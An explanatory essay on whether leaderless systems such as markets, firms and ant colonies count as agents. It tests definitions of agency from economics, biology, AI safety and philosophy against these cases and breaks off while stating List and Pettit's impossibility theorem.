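# Do markets, firms and ant colonies count as agents?

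## Why leaderless systems are used to test definitions of agency

An agent, broadly, is a system whose goals and information about how to reach them together explain its behaviour well. For example, a person's desire for medicine and her belief that the pharmacy is round the corner predict where she will walk. Philosophers, economists and biologists have long asked whether a group can also be an agent over and above its members, known as a collective agent. The question is hardest for leaderless systems, in which no member plans or commands the behaviour of the whole. Markets and ant colonies are the usual examples, and companies and government departments are partial ones. Researchers in AI safety now ask the same question about groups of AI programs.

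A price cap is a concrete case for asking whether a market is an agent. In 1979 the United States government held petrol at about $1.00 a gallon. Hugh Rockoff, an economist at Rutgers University, gives an example in an article for Econlib, an online economics library. Suppose the price without the cap would have been $1.20. A driver who buys ten gallons then seems to save $2.00. But if she waits half an hour in line, and her time is worth $8.00 an hour, the wait costs her $4.00, so she has in effect paid $1.40 a gallon. Dealers also kept some petrol back for friends, old customers and people willing to pay a little cash on the side.

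When a price is kept from rising, queues are only one possible result. During the Second World War, American sellers added fat to hamburger and made candy bars smaller, and landlords of rent-controlled flats cut back on repairs. A government can respond by setting standards, such as a minimum share of lean meat, but sellers have other ways around the controls. In the First World War, shoppers who wanted wheat flour at the official price often had to buy rye or potato flour with it. In the Second, clothing manufacturers dropped their cheaper lines, and the government repeatedly tried and failed to make them continue. Mulligan and Tsui (2016), in *The Upside-down Economics of Regulated and Otherwise Rigid Prices*, formally modeled such adjustments in competitive markets where features of a product other than its price can change.

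Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research*, reviewed studies of rent control and concluded that controls slow the growth of controlled rents but also have a wide range of adverse effects. The review covers 112 studies, and the effects include poorer quality in controlled homes and higher rents in uncontrolled ones, according to *New Review Spotlights the Unintended Consequences of Rent Control* (2024), a summary by the National Association of Home Builders, a trade body with an interest in the matter. Single episodes are harder to interpret. In March 2026, Thai drivers queued at petrol stations from Bangkok to Chiang Rai on the last day of a cap of 33 baht a litre on diesel, according to Malay Mail's *Long lines at petrol stations in Thailand as shortages worsen* (2026). War had disrupted supplies from the Middle East, officials blamed distribution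 bottlenecks, and drivers who expected a price rise had a reason to fill up early whatever effect the cap had.

In the clearer cases, a market seems to respond to an obstacle as an agent would. When a government blocks one way of sharing out scarce goods, another appears, much as a person takes a side street when the road is shut. Economists can explain this without treating the market as an agent, using the idea of equilibrium, a state that nobody involved has a reason to leave. Suppose that at $10 a sack, buyers want 100 sacks of flour and millers offer 100. At $8, buyers want 120 and millers offer only 80, leaving a shortage of 40. Without a cap, the disappointed buyers bid more, millers grind more, and the price rises back to $10. With a cap of $8, those buyers offer time or bribes instead of a higher price. Each person acts for private reasons, and nobody needs to care about the flour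 market as a whole. Returning to equilibrium doesn't by itself show that a system has aims, since a marble also rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

Rationing gives this explanation some support. Bribes and forced purchases bring in less when dealers must hold coupons to match their sales and every household is sure of a minimum, and Rockoff reports that both become less tempting. Evasion shrinks when individuals no longer profit from it, even though the goods are as scarce as before. This does not settle the matter, since a person also gives up on a goal when every way of reaching it is blocked.

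### How a test case works

Deciding whether a market is an agent requires a definition of agency, and applying the definition to such a difficult case also tests the definition. A definition can be too narrow. If agents must be able to state their goals, for example, a cat stalking a bird is not an agent, and most people would reject the definition rather than accept that conclusion.

It is harder to notice when a definition is too broad, because it never wrongly excludes anything. In *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, an old LessWrong forum discussion, one participant held that the whole world is an optimisation process, including water running downhill. Another objected that running water lacks what he called retargetability, meaning that the same mechanism can be directed at a new target. A breeder can redirect natural selection by changing a population's environment,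 and a person who acquires new tastes chooses different things by the same reasoning. He found it harder to imagine giving water a new "downhill", though he admitted that iron balls rolling on a table with movable magnets underneath might qualify. The first participant replied that one can shape the ground to make water solve all sorts of problems, and asked where the extra condition came from. The question was fair, because a condition added only to exclude water tells us little about markets unless it has some other use.

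The same discussion raised a second difficulty. World output rises over time, so one could say that the world economy maximises output, but a participant pointed out that this goal is only a story that fits the trend. The reply was that biologists also build their measure of fitness from the births and deaths they observe. Their measure is still justified because the fitness of earlier generations predicts how later ones fare. Anyone who proposes a goal for a market or colony should likewise infer it from some of the system's behaviour and test it against the rest.

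When a definition conflicts with intuition, theorists sometimes keep the definition and give up the intuition. In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, the zoologist William Morton Wheeler (1911) defined an organism by its activities, as a coordinated system that feeds, reproduces, and protects itself and usually its offspring. He accepted that this definition excludes pickled animals and dried plants, though most museums would label them organisms, and that it includes ant colonies.

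Leaderless systems are useful for testing definitions of agency because they have some of the features of human agents without the others. Humans have brains, make decisions, pursue aims and evolved by natural selection, so almost every definition counts them as agents, and considering them doesn't show how the definitions differ.

### Goals as numbers

Economists make the phrase "has a goal" exact with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An expected-utility maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a driver in a petrol shortage gives 10 to a full tank at the capped price, 6 to a full tank at the black-market price and 0 to an empty tank. She can join the queue,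 where the petrol may run out, or go straight to the black market. If the chance of getting petrol in the queue is 50 per cent, queueing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she does better on the black market. If the chance is 70 per cent, queueing has an expected utility of 7, so she does better to wait. The 6 means that she is indifferent between an expensive tank for certain and a 60 per cent chance of a cheap one. Doubling all three numbers would change none of her choices.

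Some patterns of choice fit no utility function. Suppose a collector prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible. These preferences can also lose him money. If he owns A, a dealer can offer him C in exchange for A and a small fee, then B for C and another fee, then A for B and a third fee. He accepts each trade because he prefers the painting he is offered, and he ends up with the painting he started with, having paid three fees. A series of trades like this, in which a system accepts each trade but is certain to lose overall, is called a money pump.

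The example applies to groups because a committee can be open to a money pump when none of its members is. If one member ranks the paintings A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, each ranking is consistent. By majority vote, however, the committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Consistent members therefore don't guarantee a consistent committee, and one has to examine the committee separately.

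### Smith, Hayek and Wheeler

The best-known early remark about leaderless order comes from Book IV of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), in an argument against barriers to imports. Smith wrote that when profits are roughly equal, merchants prefer to invest near home, where they know the people and the law. For example, an Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon is uneasy at having his capital so far away, so he brings part of the goods home even though he pays for extra loading and duties. Merchants also choose the trades whose produce is worth most. Because a society's revenue equals the value of what it produces, merchants who seek only their own gain raise that revenue. Smith concluded that an invisible hand leads each of them to promote "an end which was no part of his intention".

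Smith claimed less than many later readers took from him. Wight distinguishes three invisible hands in Smith's writings, which concern superstition in early belief systems, how income spreads down from the rich, and how investment is kept at home. Kennedy, in *Adam Smith and the Invisible Hand*, argues that the metaphor was modest and that economists reinvented it from the 1930s as a general rule about self-interest and the public good. Even in the famous passage, the "end" is the nation's revenue, which Smith picks out as an outside observer; the market does not choose it.

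Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, went further towards treating the market as a unit. He started from the fact that nobody has all the knowledge an economy depends on, such as which machine is idle or which ship will sail half empty. In his example, a source of tin fails or someone finds a new use for the metal, and he thought it significant that users don't need to know which. They see that tin has become more expensive and use less of it. Demand then rises for substitutes, and for substitutes of those substitutes, and most of the people making these changes never learn the cause. Hayek wrote that "the whole acts as one market" because the participants' limited fields of vision overlap enough to pass the information on.

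Hayek thought that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached the same solution as the market, and he compared the role of prices in a society to the role of personal values in one person's plans. That is close to a description of an agent. But he also held that only individuals know how much their ends matter, which leaves the society without its own scale of values. He added that when quoted prices become rigid, the same forces still operate to a considerable extent through the other terms of the contract, which would include a driver's half-hour wait in a petrol queue.

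Wheeler's claim about ants was bolder because he meant it literally. He argued that the colony "behaves as a unitary whole", keeping its identity, fighting off strangers and as a rule resisting fusion with other colonies. In his account, the queen corresponds to the egg and the sterile workers to the body. A large colony can also bud when young queens leave with bands of workers and found nearby nests, which may later become independent. He argued that colonies can repair themselves. If a young colony loses all its workers, a queen with enough stored fat rears another brood. If a colony loses its queen, a worker will often start to lay, although its unfertilised eggs cannot replace the workforce.

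One of his cases is a failed repair. Ants carefully tend the larvae of a certain beetle, which eat so much of the brood that few new workers grow up. The ants then try to turn the surviving queen larvae into workers, but they start too late in the larvae's development and produce insects that are useless as either queens or workers. This is useful evidence about agency because it shows that the colony tends towards a state it does not reach. But it shows only a tendency, and few people would explain a moss by what it knows, even though a moss feeds, reproduces and protects itself.

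Wheeler denied that the queen rules. He also rejected the "spirit of the hive", which the writer Maurice Maeterlinck used to explain the order among bees, and "entelechy", a guiding principle outside space and energy that the biologist Hans Driesch proposed for organisms in general. He left open what does coordinate the workers. Part of the modern answer is stigmergy, coordination through marks that members leave in a shared environment. Suppose two paths lead from a nest to the same food, one taking a minute to walk and the other two minutes, and ants lay scent as they walk. In four minutes, an ant on the short path completes two round trips and an ant on the long path completes one, so scent builds up faster on the short path. Later ants tend to follow the stronger scent and add to it. Soon most ants take the short path, although none has compared the two.

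### Three differences between the cases

Markets, firms, bureaucracies and colonies differ from one another in ways that matter to almost any definition of an agent.

| | Do the members share a goal? | Does the whole have a decision procedure? | Does selection act on the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | No, traders have their own ends | No, each trader decides alone | Hardly; it acts on the firms inside |
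| Firm | Partly, through a charter and pay | Yes, through managers and a board | Partly, since firms fail or grow |
| Bureaucracy | Partly, through a legal mandate | Yes, through ranks and rules | Weakly |
| Ant colony | Largely, since workers raise the queen's brood | No ruler; whether trails amount to a procedure is open | Yes, since colonies found colonies |

A shared goal among members makes it easier to name a goal for the group, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the group to be an agent. A board of rivals can still make decisions, and people who all want to leave a burning theatre may have no common plan.

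A decision procedure is a regular way of getting from several options to one choice that binds the group. Hayek's contrast between central planning and competition depends on whether such a procedure exists. People plan in both cases, but under competition many people plan separately, each for himself, and no one ever puts the options to the market as a whole. Firms have managers and charters, so they are only partly leaderless. A chief executive can order a factory to close, but firms belong among the cases because what they do over ten years also depends on thousands of employees whose choices no one at the top sees.

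Selection matters because it can make a whole look purposeful without a planner. If some colonies leave more daughter colonies than others, and the daughters resemble their parents, traits that serve the colony will spread even if they harm individual ants. Markets have no comparable lineage. One participant in the LessWrong discussion distinguished evolutionary theory, which deals with things that replicate, from economics, which deals with agents that trade. Firms fall between colonies and markets. A badly run firm goes bankrupt and a successful one opens branches, but a branch may copy very little of what made its parent succeed, and a government department can do its work poorly for decades without closing.

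## What the main definitions say about markets, firms and colonies

Firms and ant colonies fit most definitions of an agent or an optimizer fairly easily. Markets are harder to fit because several definitions require the observer to name the system's goal, and traders need not share one. Definitions that don't require a named goal tend to include markets, but they also include things that few people would call agents.

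### How small a target the system hits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure the strength of a process by how hard it would be to match its results by luck. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by the preferences of the process. Then count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached, and divide by the total. Its optimization power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

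optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all outcomes)

Suppose an ant colony has to move to one of 16 possible nest sites. If it chooses the best, only 1 outcome in 16 is at least as good, so it scores −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits. The second-best site scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. When some outcomes are more likely than others, the observer adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that are at least as good, instead of counting them. If the best site is next to the old nest, and ants wandering at random would end up there half the time, choosing it scores only 1 bit.

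The colony's score of 4 bits depends on a ranking of sites that someone has to supply. A site that ranks first for dryness may rank tenth for safety from rival colonies. An observer who ranked the chosen site first because the colony chose it would give any choice 4 bits. *Defining optimization*, a research wiki page, lists this problem among the difficult cases. Biologists can rank sites independently of the colony's choice by finding out which kinds of site let colonies raise more daughter colonies.

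A firm's owners usually supply a ranking. If a manufacturer picks the fourth most profitable of 1,024 possible production plans, it scores 8 bits, because only 4 of the 1,024 do at least as well. Ranked by workers' pay, the same plan might be in the middle and score 1 bit. Wealth also lets people and firms reach unlikely goals, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked how this quantity differs from it. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one field. He reserves the word "intelligence" for efficient optimization across many fields.

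Nobody supplies a ranking of outcomes for a market, and a participant in *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?* asked what markets maximise and what would make that quantity special. Economists often use the weaker Pareto comparison, which counts one outcome as at least as good as another if it leaves nobody worse off. If two bakers can divide up to ten whole sacks of flour and waste the rest, there are 66 possible outcomes. When each baker gets three sacks and four are wasted, 15 outcomes, including this one, are at least as good, so the result scores about 2.1 bits. When nothing is wasted, no other outcome is at least as good for both bakers, so all eleven ways of dividing the ten sacks score 6.0 bits, including the two that leave one baker with nothing. On this comparison, a market's score can reflect how well it avoids waste but not how it shares out the flour.

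The measure also needs a baseline. The forum post *How to measure optimisation power* asks what a "random try" is, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) assumes a default distribution, meaning the outcomes to expect if the system does nothing or takes a standard action. For a colony, doing nothing means staying in the old nest. It is less clear what the world looks like when a market does nothing. Everyone might keep what they own, or a ministry might hand out the goods, and the market's score depends on which of these the observer uses as the baseline.

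### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defined an optimizing system without using a ranking. Such a system tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must also keep doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even after a push. A program that computes the square root of two by improving a guess step by step also qualifies, because if someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it.

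Billiard balls on a table do not qualify, since nudging one while they are rolling changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle also fails, because the target is no smaller than the basin (both are "water inside"), and a drop that has escaped has no tendency to return.

An ant colony fits the definition well. The target is a mature colony that sends out young queens, and the basin includes a single founding queen with enough stored fat. Wheeler's young colony that loses its workers is still in the basin, but his colony with beetle larvae may be past the edge, which Flint calls the death of an optimizing system. Flint's closest example is a tree, which can grow a new trunk after it is cut down. He argues that the tree has no separate part that optimizes the rest. A person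 can't earn money without a liver, but it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is the part that pursues the money. The same reasoning applies to a colony's queen.

Firms also qualify, although profit has no fixed target. Flint gives the example of a person who wants to make money, and notes that a bank balance has no upper bound, so the person seeks ever more money instead of a set amount. A company that loses its chief executive or a warehouse usually goes back to seeking profit, but bankruptcy puts it outside the basin of states from which it can recover.

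For a market, the answer depends on what the observer holds fixed. In the flour example, if snow blocks the roads for a week, the price rises above $10 and falls back when deliveries resume. But if a fashion for rye bread cuts demand for wheat flour by 40 sacks at every price, buyers want only 60 sacks at $10. At $8 they want 80 sacks and millers offer 80, so the price settles there and $10 is no longer the target.

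A market still counts as an optimizing system when tastes and wealth change if its target set is every state in which buyers want exactly as much as millers offer, whatever people's tastes. Flint allows this kind of target. A tree that loses a branch grows into a different full-sized tree, and all full-sized trees belong to its target set. But the market's larger target does not specify who gets the flour. If a banker's fortune passes to a hundred labourers, flour that would have gone into his cakes goes into their bread and, as with the satellite, nothing in the system restores the earlier division.

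Flint also requires a physically closed system that contains both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. If the petrol market includes only drivers and dealers, a price cap is an outside disturbance, and the queues look like a way round it. If the system also includes the government, the cap is part of the system's own behaviour, and the queues are just a result of it.

A participant in the older forum discussion wanted retargetability as a condition for optimization, and Flint treats it as a matter of degree. He asks whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells can do this in a robot, but no change that small can do it in a ball rolling down a valley. A tree is in between, because one would have to change the genes in all its cells. A firm is fairly close to the robot, since its board can vote to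 switch a shipyard to making wind turbines. A colony is closer to the tree, because its trails and nests depend on inherited responses in thousands of workers. In a market, changing one shopper's tastes has no noticeable effect, but one line in a tax law can shift the outcome. With a $4 tax on each sack in the original flour market, buyers pay $12, millers keep $8, and sales settle at 80 sacks. The law works only because the millers pay the tax, so a small change in its text requires a large change in the system.

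All three cases can therefore count as optimizing systems, but so can the ball. Flint does not claim that all such systems are agents, and he treats the tree as one that is not. A reviewer of his essay objected that the definition leaves out learning, which the reviewer thinks turns optimization into agency. On this view, an agent can steer many possible worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this condition, the reviewer argued, the definition puts pandemics and runaway global warming in the same class as dangerous AI, although they need quite different remedies.

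Requiring agents to learn as well does not clearly exclude markets. Hayek's users of tin economise whatever the cause of the shortage, and a participant in the forum discussion counted the market as an optimization process because it solves a problem and learns from the past. Individual merchants might do all of that learning, but the market's behaviour can also improve when no merchant learns anything, if those who guess badly go bankrupt and leave the trade to those who happened to guess well.

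### Beliefs and desires as a way to predict

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whether something is an agent depends partly on how an observer chooses to explain it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his contrast between the physical stance and the intentional stance. An observer taking the physical stance predicts what a system will do from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system "as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern what it does. The intentional stance is warranted when it predicts the system's behavior better than the alternatives.

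Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, which Newton's laws explain directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when the temperature drops below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well is a clear case for the intentional stance, because its mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and useful.

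Yudkowsky made this test stricter by treating it as a problem of compression. Suppose one person has to send another a full description of what a system did. Calling the system an optimizer with a particular aim and strength takes up part of the message, so the claim is worth making only if it shortens the rest by more than it adds. There must also be no simpler description. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" conveys everything that "it wants to land heads" does. On this account, talk of goals is most useful when an observer can disturb a system and can't predict the steps that follow, but can still predict where it will end up.

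Firms do well on this test, because a rival can better predict whether an airline will match a fare cut by considering what the airline wants than by studying each of its employees. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit propose a stricter test, which sets conditions for a group to have beliefs and aims of its own.

The rule that ants follow the stronger scent trail is a strong rival to explaining a colony's behavior by its goals. Suppose a short path opens after the ants have laid heavy scent on a long one. An observer who thinks the colony wants the shortest route will expect it to switch, but the scent rule implies that it may stay on the long path. The same kind of rule can trap ants in an ant mill, a closed loop in which they follow one another. When the two explanations predict different things, an experiment can decide between them.

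For a market, the rival explanation is the ordinary one, which takes the intentional stance only towards the traders, each with their own beliefs and desires. The claim that "the market wants petrol to go to whoever will give up most for it" predicts queues and bribes under a price cap. The traders' self-interest predicts both, and also explains why evasion shrinks when dealers must account for coupons. An observer who knows nothing about the traders might still find it useful to describe the market as wanting things. Yudkowsky accepted that the test depends on what the observer knows, and thought that a powerful enough mind might predict even a human being without mentioning goals.

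### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* turns "predicts better" into a number. Its authors compare two families of explanation for the same behaviour. A device is a rule that gives the system's next action, or the odds of each action, from what it has sensed and done so far. An agent is a goal, written as a utility function, together with a planner that usually takes the best action for that goal and sometimes makes a mistake. Each family contains many candidates with different weights, and the weighted average of their predictions is the probability that the family gives to what the system did. Call these probabilities M(agent) and M(device). If the two families start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives:

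P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) ÷ (M(agent) + M(device))

This fixes a weakness in optimization power that a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had pointed out. Suppose any optimizer in the area would exert at least 100 bits. A result worth 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce something as good only once in 1,024 tries. The evidence depends on how probable the result is with an optimizer and without one.

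Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, along paths the experimenter chose. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. Each score is minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability under each family, so a lower score means a better fit. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, agents scored 11.31 and devices 18.16, which makes the path about 940 times more probable under the agent family. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, agents scored 37.48 and devices 18.01.

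The method classified a triangle that followed the walls as a device, because the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" covers everything it did, even though an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The method still classified it as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a triangle following a simple rule would rarely get there.

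On the path most relevant to markets, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent with a single fixed goal fitted this path worse than devices did, scoring 92.14 against 64.49, but an agent that could switch goals fitted it far better than either, at 30.30. Each switch adds a penalty that grows with time. At the hundredth step the penalty is about 6 on the same scale, nearly as large as the margin by which the agent explanation won on the straight path to the magenta balloon. So a system can change its goal and still count as an agent, as long as it does so rarely. A market whose apparent goal shifts whenever tastes change or wealth moves between people would incur this penalty repeatedly.

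A simple market also has a short device description. In the flour example, a rule that raises the price by $1 for every 20 sacks of shortage takes the price from $8 to $10. The agent description, "make sales match demand", is about as short, so the flour market, like the thermostat, could be classed as an agent or as a device.

The method is easier to apply to a firm. A firm's inputs (prices, laws, offers) and outputs (orders, hires, lawsuits) are easy to list, and the single goal of seeking profit may replace thousands of separate rules. A licensing office that grants a permit whenever the form is complete is much closer to a device, and its rulebook is the device description. A colony choosing between two paths follows a short scent rule, which favours the device explanation. Behaviour that needs more planning would favour the agent explanation.

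These verdicts also depend on how the method penalises complexity. One option weights each description by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A device description can then contain a whole planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner's code. Another option also penalises computing time, but it doesn't count the time the agent family spends planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. The choice of penalty could decide whether a whole economy counts as an agent, because finding prices that balance every trade at once may take a great deal of computing. Orseau and colleagues tested the method only on the grid, and they suggest checking how far it agrees with human judgements.

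### A boundary drawn by statistics

The free-energy account, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, starts from a system's boundary instead of its goals. A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside, in the sense that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside from looking at the inside. In symbols:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

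The blanket has two parts. Sensory states affect the inside but are not affected by it, while active states affect the outside but are not affected by it. In a living cell, the membrane and its receptors would form the blanket. *As One and Many* (2025) restates the central claim that one can describe any system with a stable boundary of this kind as minimizing its variational free energy.

Free energy is the sum of surprise and the gap between the system's beliefs about the outside and the beliefs that the evidence supports. Surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system's model gives to what it senses. The gap is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Suppose a bakery chain's model gives a 10 per cent chance to a day of very poor sales. When such a day comes, the surprise is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. If the managers also misread the cause, free energy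 is higher than 2.3 by the size of the gap. The chain can close the gap by improving its beliefs, and it can reduce later surprise by cutting prices to bring customers back.

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) conclude in *The Markov blankets of life* that anything with a Markov blanket is in some sense an "agent" that gathers evidence for its own existence. They also argue that blankets nest, from the parts of a cell up to organisms and their social surroundings. They recognize that this account of agency may be too broad, because it would count two pendulum clocks hanging from the same movable beam as inferring each other's states. The clocks fall into step, and the beam is a Markov blanket between them.

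They responded by separating "mere" active inference, which the clocks perform when they keep time with each other, from "adaptive" active inference, which they say a system needs to be autonomous. An adaptive system has a model of how its possible actions would turn out and chooses among them. For example, an animal is adaptive if it keeps away from a riverbank because it expects to drown there.

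A firm meets the stricter condition when its managers compare forecasts for several plans and choose one. Its boundary is also reasonably clear, since much of its contact with the outside passes through staff who buy, sell and sign contracts. A market's blanket is hard to find. If the inside is what buyers want and the outside is the weather, a bad harvest affects buyers through prices, but a cold spell may directly make them want more bread. The blanket would then have to include the buyers themselves, leaving little inside. Some traders do forecast, but nobody chooses a course of action for the market. A market therefore counts as an agent under the loose version only if someone can find a blanket for it, and it does not count under the stricter one.

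Kirchhoff and colleagues add that a group of systems with Markov blankets forms a larger such system only when the behaviour of the whole feeds back on the parts. Markets do meet this condition, since prices feed back on traders, as trails feed back on ants in a colony.

*Active Inferants* (Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021) is the best worked-out application to ants, but it gives less evidence about colonies as agents than one might expect. It simulated colonies of 10, 30, 50 and 70 ants in a T-shaped maze for 2,000 steps, with the food moving to the other arm every 500 steps. Each ant could sense scent only on its own square and the eight around it, preferred squares with more scent, and laid scent only on the way home from the food. Colonies of every size found the food. In an example run with a strong preference for scent, the trails settled on one arm and gradually shifted to the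 other after the food moved. This did not happen in a run where the ants had no preference for scent.

Each simulated ant calculates free energy individually, and Friedman and colleagues note that their model describes the decisions of a single forager, "not the colony as an entity". They use the framework as a statistical tool and make no claim about what real ants are doing. The simulated ants prefer scent and have no preference for food, yet the colony ends up collecting food. An observer could reasonably call food the colony's goal, even though no ant has that goal.

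Philosophers have also objected that the free-energy account admits too much. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) distinguish two uses of Markov blankets. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are features of a statistical model that help a researcher see which variables she can ignore. "Friston blankets" are supposed to be real boundaries between an agent and its environment. Pearl blankets have good empirical support but can settle few philosophical questions, while Friston blankets could settle more but need strong theoretical assumptions. A statistician who fits a model to flour prices and finds a blanket in it has found a Pearl blanket, which does not show that the market has a boundary in the way that a cell does.

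### Signs in behaviour alone

One can also put goals and boundaries aside and look for four signs that an outside observer could check:

- The pattern persists over time and adapts when conditions change.
- Past interactions affect later behaviour in a way that no single member accounts for.
- Different interventions produce different, structured responses, and not just general decline.
- After a disruption the pattern recovers.

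Markets show all four signs. When a currency collapses, people go on trading in foreign money or in goods. Stocks, contracts and debts preserve the effects of past trade, and no one trader holds them all. A price cap produces queues, while a trade ban sends goods through middlemen in other countries. Trade often revives after a war. Firms' files and contracts outlast their staff, and firms respond differently to a strike and to a lawsuit. Ant colonies' trails outlast the ants that laid them, and some colonies replace lost workers.

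But a river shows much the same signs. It persists while its water changes, and its bed keeps the shape of old floods, which no single drop of water accounts for. A dam can add a lake to it, a canal can add a second channel, and after a landslide it flows through or around the debris. So someone who finds that the invisible hand shows all four signs may still be unsure whether the market is an agent.

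A more sceptical reply is that a market is not a separate thing. On this view, its behaviour is one way of adding up many individuals' dealings, and it is fairly predictable only because people are alike in some respects. This is a good reason not to attribute a mind to the market, but it doesn't settle whether the total behaves like a single chooser. The committee's decisions about the paintings were also just a sum of its members' votes, and one still had to examine the committee's preferences separately from theirs.

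## Philosophical arguments for and against corporate agents

Philosophers who defend collective agents usually start with companies, which have charters, boards and written rules for making decisions. Peter French did so in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises his argument that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who answers to whom and rules for reaching corporate decisions. On French's account, this structure combines the intentions and acts of many people into one decision, which an observer can describe as something the corporation did intentionally.

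Suppose three executives of an oil company vote to buy a refinery. One wants it because it is near his home town, another hopes for a promotion, and the third thinks it is a good investment. Under the company's rules, their vote settles the matter, so it is true both that "three people raised their hands" and that "the company decided to buy a refinery". If the company also has a policy of owning its own refineries, then on French's view it bought this one for corporate reasons, whatever the executives' own motives. A crowd outside the refinery gates has no such rules, so its members' shouting does not count as a decision by the crowd.

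Rules of this kind can produce a decision without a reason. If a club tosses a coin to choose where to hold its annual dinner, the result is the club's decision, but nobody could predict it from what the club wants. Policies therefore matter more to French's argument than voting rules do, because a policy links one decision to the next. Critics also point out that an organisation chart may not show how people actually make decisions. If the chief executive settles purchases informally and the board approves them without discussion, the chart presents one person's decision as the corporation's.

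### Beliefs, goals and the capacity to act

The test that List and Pettit proposed in their book *Group Agency* (2011) does not depend on charts. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on it and gives three conditions for an agent:

- It has representational states, which encode how things are, as beliefs do.
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, as desires do.
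- It can act on its surroundings on the basis of both.

Someone who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. List argues that robots, animals and organised groups can also be agents in this sense, acting on beliefs and desires. He treats moral agency as more demanding, so a group could be an agent without being fit to be blamed for anything.

List draws his argument that some groups really are agents from social science. Economists' theory of the firm and "realist" theories of international relations treat firms and states as rational actors, and List holds that we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise. He argues that if an explanation can't do without a property, we have a provisional reason to believe that the property is real, as physicists have for electromagnetic fields. For Dennett, a system is an agent by definition if we can usefully predict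 its behaviour by treating it as one, but for List this predictability is only evidence that the system meets the three conditions.

The group's states also have to be more than a redescription of its members' states. If "the court believes that the defendant is liable" just meant "most of the judges believe it", we would not need to mention the court's beliefs.

### Three judges and a contract

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) addressed this problem using a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Let p be "there was a valid contract" and q be "the defendant's behaviour would breach a contract of that kind". In law, the defendant is liable if and only if p and q are both true.

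| | p | q | p and q (liable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent. But if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. Judges 1 and 3 form the majority that finds a valid contract, and judges 2 and 3 form the majority that finds a breach, but only judge 3 finds both and therefore holds the defendant liable.

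The court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability, in which case the defendant is found not liable by two votes to one. Or it can vote only on p and q and derive the verdict from those votes, in which case the defendant is liable. Legal scholars called this conflict the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that has to form connected judgments, even if the questions come up on different days.

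They give the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. Suppose the budget can cover either policy alone, but not both without other cuts. One third of the members want both policies and accept the other cuts. Another third want only the tax cut, and the rest want only the defence spending, so neither group sees a need for other cuts. The party then votes two to one for the tax cut, for the defence spending and against the cuts needed to pay for both.

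### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who judge p, q, "p and q", and the negation of "p and q". It places three conditions on the rule that turns their judgments into the group's:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual judgments, provided each person's own judgments are rational.
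- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person holds which set of judgments.
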